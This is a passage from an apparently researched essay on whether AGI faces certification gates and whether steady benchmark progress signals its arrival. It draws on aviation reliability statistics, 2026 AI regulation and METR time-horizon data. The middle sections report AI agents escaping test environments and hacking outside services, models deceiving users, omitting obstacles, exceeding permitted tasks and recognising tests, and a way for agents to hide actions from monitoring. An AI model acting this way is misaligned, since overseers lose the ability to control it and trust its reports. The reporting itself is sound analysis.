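A broader definition of AGI includes robots, for which the claims about fast trial and error are much weaker. Developers can train robot software in simulation, with thousands of virtual robots practising at once, but simulators still handle contact, friction and soft materials imperfectly. Because robots can injure people, developers also have to test them cautiously. They can copy the control software for free, but someone still has to build and maintain each robot.

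## Certification and permission to operate

A public authority must approve an artificial heart before anyone can sell it and a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but no authority has to approve a language model. People who expect AGI soon often list this among its advantages over hardware goals. How much time it saves depends on what counts as a technology's arrival.

### Existence, permission and widespread use

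The arrival of a technology can mean any of three events, which may be years apart: its makers have an example that does the job (existence), the law allows people to use it for that job (permission), or a large share of the people who could use it do so (widespread use). A certification gate, an official approval that a product needs before anyone may use it, mainly delays permission but can also delay existence.

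Concorde first flew in March 1969, and the British and French authorities certified it for passengers late in 1975. Certification accounts for only part of those years, since the makers were still redesigning the aircraft and the production model was much longer than the prototypes. Fuel costs and the American ban on supersonic flight over land kept Concorde from widespread use.

Artificial hearts need permission at an earlier stage. An American maker needs the FDA's consent before surgeons can try the device in patients, and designers learn about clots and strokes from those trials. The FDA was fairly lenient with the AbioCor, approving it under a humanitarian exemption for devices that serve few patients. The exemption requires evidence of probable benefit rather than full proof of effectiveness.

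| Event | Artificial heart | Supersonic airliner | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Makers need consent for trials in patients | Makers need a permit for test flights | No approval needed to train or test |
| Permission | Device approval | Certificate for the design and a licence for each airline | No general approval; rules for some uses, such as medicine |
| Widespread use | Depends on surgeons, hospitals and results | Depends on fuel, routes and orders | Access within days; changes in working habits take longer |

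### What certification demands

Aviation has demanding certification requirements. To get a type certificate, the approval of an aircraft's design, a manufacturer must show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable" and that no single fault can cause it. Regulators interpret "extremely improbable" as about one occurrence per billion flight hours, a figure based on a rough calculation. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems had caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and divided this rate among them, which gives one per billion hours for each.

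Test flights cannot show a rate that low. Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials do not affect one another. The chance that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is only 5%, an unbroken run of n successes would be a surprising result for a system that fails so often, and testers can claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p. The number of trials they need comes from

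(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below p, testers need about 3/p trials without a failure, a result that statisticians call the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the number of trials, n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. If one failure occurs during the test, the testers need about 4.7/p trials.

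To show that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to fly that many. Concorde flew a little over 5,000 test hours before certification, which by the same rule shows only that its rate of catastrophic failure was below about one in 1,700 hours.

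*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) did this calculation for cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Showing that the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Injuries are some seventy times as common as deaths, so the fleet could show that it was no worse on that measure by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months.

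Kalra and Paddock concluded that a regulator cannot have proof of driverless cars' fatality rate before it allows them on the road, and recommended pilot programs and rules that change as evidence comes in. But according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a crash by an immature system could provoke enough anger to stop the whole industry.

The rule of three also holds only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software dependability, points out in a quotation in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Strictly, a developer that updates its software partway through the test has to start again, and AI developers replace their models every few months.

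Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the obvious ways around this arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Engineers can age a mechanical part quickly by running it hot or fast, but software does not wear out. Statisticians can fit a curve to the failure rate as programmers remove bugs, but they would have to extend the curve far beyond their data to reach one in a billion. Separate teams can write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, but the benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and establishing that would take as much testing as before. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Copies of one AI model that check one another's work are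 likely to share even more of their mistakes.

Aviation regulators judge critical software largely by how its makers produced it. The industry standard, DO-178C, lists 71 objectives for the most critical programs, including tracing the code to written requirements and testing every condition that affects a decision. Nobody could do this for a large language model today, because its behaviour comes from billions of trained numbers and no written requirement corresponds to any of them. If AGI had to meet this standard, it would be delayed for a long time.

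Under the rule of three, an AI developer needs fewer tests when the acceptable failure rate is higher. To show that an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, does something disastrous in fewer than one task in a million, a developer needs three million test tasks without a disaster, which it could run in parallel if it had enough chips. But the test tasks must resemble real ones, and the agent must behave the same way in tests as it would outside them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of recognising tests in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the previous model. If a system acts more carefully when it suspects a test, three million tasks without a disaster may show very little about how it behaves in real use.

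### The case that AGI faces no gate

A laboratory can train a model and use it for its own research without anyone's permission, so AGI could exist before the public hears of it. OpenAI used the GPT-6.2 models internally before their release, with controls that Mowshowitz describes as similar to those on outside use. It released them on 17 November 2026 in ChatGPT Work, its Codex programming tool and its developer interface, according to Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. No official had to approve the release, whereas Concorde's makers waited more than six years between first flight and certification.

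This argument is strongest on the question of whether AGI exists. The narrow definition of AGI describes what a system can do, so a model that only its developer uses could meet it. The argument also works for permission to use AI in most office work, since no law stops a firm from using it to write software or summarise contracts.

The difference between AGI and hardware is weaker for widespread use. Releasing a model gives people access, but they still have to find uses for it and come to trust it. Purchases by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months, as Mowshowitz noted in late November, but they started from such a small base that they had not noticeably affected the economy. The law also reserves some cognitive work for licensed people. An AI can draft a prescription, an audit opinion or a bridge design, but a doctor, auditor or engineer generally has to approve it and answer for it.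 Legislators would have to change many such rules before AGI, broadly defined, could arrive.

### Government rules in 2026

The European Union comes closest to requiring approval for AI models themselves. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

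Despite these powers, a provider does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, though the developer of a very large model has to notify it. Enforcement has so far consisted mostly of questions. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36.

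By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Its signatories complained that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. An aviation authority also relies heavily on a manufacturer's data, but it examines the data before passengers board.

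Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned offering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a general-purpose image tool does not break the law merely because it can produce such images. The provider is in breach if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them without major technical changes and the safeguards do not reliably prevent this. Even under this ban, the provider judges its own safeguards first and officials check afterwards.

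The EU has postponed its stricter duties for high-risk uses of AI, although the technology itself is not behind schedule. The duties will apply from December 2027 to areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. According to Legal 500, the official reasons were that the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late.

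American states mostly require disclosure. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been much closer to a permission requirement, but the governor negotiated a final text more like California's. Illinois has banned the use of AI to provide psychotherapy since August 2025, although licensed therapists may use it for administrative help.

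The federal government has chosen voluntary commitments over law. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" that commits the companies to internal controls and an outside auditor. Trump described it as self-policing, according to the Associated Press. The accord does not require companies to get anyone's approval, and courts cannot enforce it.

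Sector rules are stricter, and they apply to uses of AI that a regulator already oversees. A company that sells software to diagnose disease usually needs the FDA's authorisation, and by 2025 the agency had authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI. The FDA also lets makers submit a plan for future updates with the first application, so they don't have to apply again for each one. This partly solves the problem Strigini raised, because it covers only changes the maker can describe in advance.

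Cars are unusual because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and for a long time those standards did not cover driving software. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that a self-driving car could meet all of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars. Rules like these would apply to AGI in the narrow sense only when someone used it in a hospital or a car.

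### Pauses and a shelved model

The delays that OpenAI imposed on itself in 2026 look more like gates, because they stopped work in advance. In July its agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI then halted some reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for models it meant to release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It started that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

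In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026).

OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying on 28 September that it would not go ahead with the release planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model deceived its users more than its predecessor did and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

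| Delay | Length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Training of models for release, summer | 2 weeks | Training resumed under tighter security |
| Largest planned training run | Under 6 weeks, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents | The run began on 28 August |
| Training of the most capable models | At most 11 days, counting from the escape on 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October |
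| Next Astra model, planned for October | Between 2½ and 7 weeks, depending on the planned day | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November |

Even if none of these delays overlapped, they would total about 16 weeks at most. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. GPT-6.2 might have come sooner without the pauses, but it still followed within eleven weeks, about half the average gap between OpenAI's releases from 2023 to 2025.

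The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, so the certification was less independent than it looked. But after the grounding, Boeing could not decide when the aircraft would fly again.

OpenAI wrote the standard that its models have to meet, the Preparedness Framework, which rates how dangerous a model's abilities could be. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking ability, and the model was its first public one rated High for helping to improve AI. The company released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Under this system, a high rating leads to more precautions but does not bar release.

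Outsiders also cannot easily tell what standard of behaviour a model must meet. The shelved GPT-6.1 had failed partly because of how it described its work to users. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it had met, a problem that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception". Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 may still be better than GPT-6.1 in this respect. An aircraft maker would have to show the authority that it had corrected the fault.

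Some outsiders have begun to check AI companies' systems. The Straits Times reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found, among other weaknesses, a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from its monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes and had no power to delay a release until they did.

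None of these rules or pauses is therefore a gate like aviation certification, in which an outside authority must approve a product before use, against a standard its maker cannot change. The claim that AGI faces no certification gate is still correct for training and most uses, but it would need revising if governments used their existing powers to require prior approval.

### A deliberate slowdown

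Governments and companies could also agree to slow down. In November the AI Futures Project forecast that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Mowshowitz, who quotes the forecast, notes that such a slowdown would push the dates back.

The hardware goals have no close parallel. No group of heart makers ever had a working permanent heart and agreed to keep it from patients. Objections to noise and possible effects on the atmosphere helped to end the American supersonic airliner, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union carried on with theirs. The nearest case is Project Orion, an American design for a spacecraft propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. In the late 1950s its engineers hoped to reach Mars by 1965. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space made the design illegal to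 fly, and the project ended soon afterwards. But the treaty was a response to worries about weapons and fallout, not an attempt to delay a Mars landing.

A closer precedent comes from biology, where leading scientists called in 1974 for a halt to certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976. The slowdown worked, but it was brief and covered a small community with little money at stake.

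AI developers have much more to lose by stopping. Rai notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called for a slower pace in September, yet two months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz's November reviews also cover new models from Google and Anthropic. Companies would need a way to tell whether rivals were keeping to an agreement. OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to compare developers' progress in pretraining, but this would miss gains from later stages of training. There is no agreement so far, but the EU is pressing for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that the EU sees a better chance since President Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November.

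If a slowdown did come, it would differ from the delays to the hardware goals because people have more reason to slow AI down the closer it seems to AGI. Blood clotting, by contrast, is a problem for an artificial heart however close its designers are to success. The pressure to slow AI down has had almost no effect on progress so far, so a forecaster who extends past trends will leave it out.

The length of the delay would depend on the terms of the pause. A six-month pause would delay AGI by about six months, or less if researchers used the time to prepare. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until security and alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) are in a much better state. Nobody knows how long that would take. AGI would then be delayed by an unsolved technical problem, as the permanent artificial heart has been since 1969.

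## Steady benchmark progress and the distance left

Many people see rising scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers can score, as the best evidence that AGI differs from long-deferred hardware goals. They argue that deferred goals stall. No crew has travelled far beyond the Moon, and no airliner has carried passengers faster than sound since 2003. AI benchmark scores, by contrast, keep rising, so by this standard AGI is not a deferred goal. A deliberate slowdown would interrupt that progress.

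A goal can be overdue even while progress toward it continues. The record for survival on an artificial heart rose about a thousandfold, from 64 hours in 1969 to more than eight years by 2026, but in those decades developers did not produce a permanent artificial heart. The record can rise without the goal being met because it reflects only the longest-surviving patient, and the goal is a device that most patients can keep.

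Progress on a measure is steady when its value follows a regular curve, usually one that doubles in equal periods. If a measure now stands at M and doubles every d months, it reaches a target value M* after

months left = d × log₂(M*/M).

This formula works only if the forecaster knows the target, reaching the target means reaching the goal, and the doubling time holds. Chess met all three conditions. Programs' ratings rose for decades on the scale that ranks human players, and the target was the world champion's rating. In a 1990 book, the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended this trend and forecast that a computer would beat the best human by 2000. Deep Blue did so in 1997. Herbert Simon had no such trend to extend when he made his forecast in 1957.

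### How METR measures time horizons

METR, one of the organisations that reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, publishes the best-known series for AI. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR collected tasks, mostly in software, whose results a program can check. It had people who knew the field, but not the background to the particular task, do them and recorded how long they took. Each AI then attempted the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the staff fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to each AI's results. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t has the form

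P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where h is the 50% horizon and k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/k). That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if k is 1, and about a tenth if k is 0.6. Neither figure is the time that the AI itself spends working, as Joel Becker of METR stressed at an AI Engineer conference in 2025.

Most of the values in the table come from the journalist Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last comes from METR.

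| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval: 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series, which starts with models from 2019. It has doubled faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR put the recent doubling time at 89 days, and the UK's AI Security Institute later estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months.

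The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Estimating a horizon requires some tasks that the AI fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest METR had. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now treats any value above 16 hours as unreliable. Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would need for them. She had forecast in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about half that within weeks. Longer tasks would help, but timing a skilled person on a month-long task takes a month. Becker expects that METR will eventually be unable to build and check long enough tasks between evaluations.

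The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treated each task's average human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the calculation with uncertain human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 2.3-fold error is about 1.2 doublings, or five months of progress at the recent pace, so it matters little to a long-range forecast. The check could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the growth rate.

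A doubling of the time horizon also represents different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. He found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models took roughly twenty months, starting in early 2023, to make the first gain and about a year to make the second. If Fithian is right, the horizon chart understates how much AI progress sped up after 2024.

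### An index without a top, and tests that fill up

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, and a model's expected score depends on the gap between them. The best model's index rose from about 126 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). Epoch puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR found that growth in Anthropic's own index had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, though EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026)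 notes that the cause is uncertain.

The index and the time horizon agree fairly well. Among the models METR has tested, about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 4.3 months. But neither scale has a point marked AGI, which limits both as guides to when it will arrive. An index of 167 is 17 points above GPT-5, but nobody knows how many points remain before AGI.

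Tests scored as percentages have a maximum score, and AI has been reaching it quickly. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The best model scored about 0.5% at release, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the puzzles) that used memory-management features OpenAI designed. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models and has said it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

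FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated. Epoch had corrected the set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

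These results show substantial progress, but each time AI reaches the top of a test, testers learn that the test demanded less than they had thought. When the original ARC-AGI test came out in 2019, many people considered it a good measure of general intelligence. Models now score about 98% on it, and its makers have moved on to a third version because the first no longer separates AI from people.

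### Fusion had a rising score and a known target

Fusion reactors were on Palko's list of goals that proved harder than people expected, and fusion research has had a measure that rose as regularly as the time horizon. A reactor heats deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei fuse. About a fifth of the energy released stays in the gas and helps to keep it hot, and the rest escapes with neutrons. Let n be the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, T the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV, where 1 keV is about 12 million degrees), and τ the time in which the gas loses its heat. The gas loses heat at a rate of 3nT/τ. It heats itself at a rate of (n²/4) × R × E, where R is the reaction rate at that temperature and E is the energy that each reaction leaves behind. The gas keeps itself hot, a state called ignition, when the two rates are equal. Rearranging gives

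n × T × τ = 12T² / (R × E).

The left side is the triple product. Between 10 and 20 keV, R grows roughly as T², so the right side is nearly constant at about 3 × 10²¹ keV s/m³. A reactor that still needs outside heating has a lower target. If Q is the fusion power divided by the outside heating power, the required triple product is the ignition value divided by (1 + 5/Q). That is a sixth of the ignition value for Q = 1 and two thirds for Q = 10.

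Wurzel and Hsu (2022), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain as measured against the Lawson criterion*, compiled the triple products of decades of experiments. In tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold the gas in a magnetic field, the best value rose more than ten-thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. It doubled about every two years, as fast as the number of transistors on a chip. The rise stopped after Japan's JT-60U reached about 1.5 × 10²¹, half of the ignition value. The next step required a much larger machine. In 2006, a group of governments agreed to build ITER, a tokamak in France, and expected it to start in 2016, but research there is now due to begin in 2034.

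Laser fusion reached its target in December 2022, when a tiny fuel pellet at the National Ignition Facility in California released 3.15 megajoules of energy after being compressed by lasers that delivered 2.05. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid. A power station would also have to fire several times a second, make its own tritium and withstand the neutrons for years. The triple product does not measure any of this.

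Fusion therefore shows two ways a steady measure can mislead, even with a known target. The tokamak trend broke when the next doubling required a machine that took decades to pay for and build, and laser fusion passed the target without coming close to a working power station. AI developers also need larger and more expensive machines for each big step, although private investors have so far provided the money much faster than governments did for ITER.

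Nobody has an equation for AGI like the one for ignition. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that AI lacks even a proper scale. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but one more point on a benchmark may be a trivial gain in ability or an enormous one. OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, has the same problem. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

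### How long a horizon would be enough?

Since the target is missing, the formula can be applied to several possible ones. If AGI requires a 50% horizon of one work month, one work year or ten work years, and the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, the formula gives these dates.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 16 hours | Date if it doubles every 4 months | Date if it doubles every 7 months |
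|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Ten work years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | August 2029 | March 2032 |

The required horizons differ 120-fold, but the dates in each column differ by only two to four years. If exponential growth continues, a large error in the required horizon changes the estimated date by only a few years. This is the best reply to anyone who dismisses AI trends because AGI has no agreed threshold.

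The reply depends on AGI being somewhere on this scale. It may not be if a 50% success rate is too low for tasks of any length. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that there is no data for 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those curves would rise in the same way. The tasks may also leave out much of what a job demands. METR lists several differences between its tasks and ordinary work, and Nathan Witkin cites them in *Against the METR graph*. A program scores every task, so few tasks call for value judgements. None involves dealing with other agents, few involve using a scarce resource well, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a model that can finish a 12-hour programming task can do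 more for an employer than one limited to four-minute tasks. Measuring how much more takes data from real work, which two companies have published.

### What AI agents finish at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's researchers hand many of their tasks to AI agents. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded, excluding tasks with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks.

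In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported that agents' success rate at completing tasks on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes the company's caution that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. This could distort the trend in either direction, raising the success rate if researchers learned what agents do well and lowering it if they began to trust agents with harder work.

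Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 essay, that such data contradict the benchmark trend. By his reading, AI agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model, and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's horizons from the Epoch index gives roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast progress, is off by more than a hundredfold.

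Naam raised the figure from OpenAI's data because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and because the agents' tools sometimes fail. These adjustments favour AI, but he reports that his conclusions hardly change without them.

Much of the gap arises because METR timed people who had the right skills but were new to the task, whereas OpenAI's estimates concern work the researchers know well. METR has estimated that a specialist could finish some of its tasks up to ten times faster than the people it timed. Naam accepts this but replies that his gaps are larger than tenfold. Dividing them by ten leaves a gap of about three- to fourfold, which is roughly two doublings, or eight months at the recent pace. Without that correction, the gap is a little over five doublings, or about 21 months.

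A delay of eight or 21 months would not make AGI a deferred goal. Naam's other claim, that the gap is growing, would matter far more, because the horizon on real work would then be doubling more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's 80% length grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If the typical task lengths in its two ranges are three and six hours, fitting METR's curve to those rates gives a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the benchmark pace. The fitted 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. The agents thus appear to have improved rapidly on long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones. The calculation is fragile because two points determine the curve exactly and 17 minutes is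 far below the two-hour minimum of the data. It still suggests that Naam is right about 80% success and that his argument would look much weaker at 50%.

The gap at 50% is also smaller. METR's estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, was about six hours, six to seven times the 55 minutes that the March data imply. The difference between specialists and newcomers could explain the whole gap. However, OpenAI's staff may have been using a better model by March, which would make the true gap larger.

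The average over all tasks hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. AGI by definition covers the full range of cognitive work, so the weakest kinds matter more than the average, just as the most entangled part matters more than the average part in McNerney and colleagues' model.

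### Work that no program can score

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and benchmarks tend to use the same kinds of task. Progress may therefore be fastest where it is easiest to measure. METR tried to address this in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

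In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who graded the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models did improve at designing tests, as METR rated those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But two verbal grades a year apart are not enough to show a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

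Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which a group centred on Princeton University gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' attempts and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, but they dropped them after trying them on poor data, and stopped with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The sample is small and the reviewers knew they were judging AI-written papers, but the agents failed in judgement and persistence, which short tasks with checkable answers hardly test.

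METR has also tried measuring AI progress in money. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement for the same cost. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, of about 1% and 1.5%. AI was more cost-effective than people for small improvements but less so for large ones. The scale has a meaningful endpoint, where AI is cheaper at every budget that matters, but METR has too few results to plot a trend.

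### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of long-deferred goals usually turn out too early, but recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too late. Benjamin Todd, who also wrote *The case for AGI by 2030*, reviewed the previous 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events, underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and things they expected within six months usually happened within six to eighteen months.

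| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
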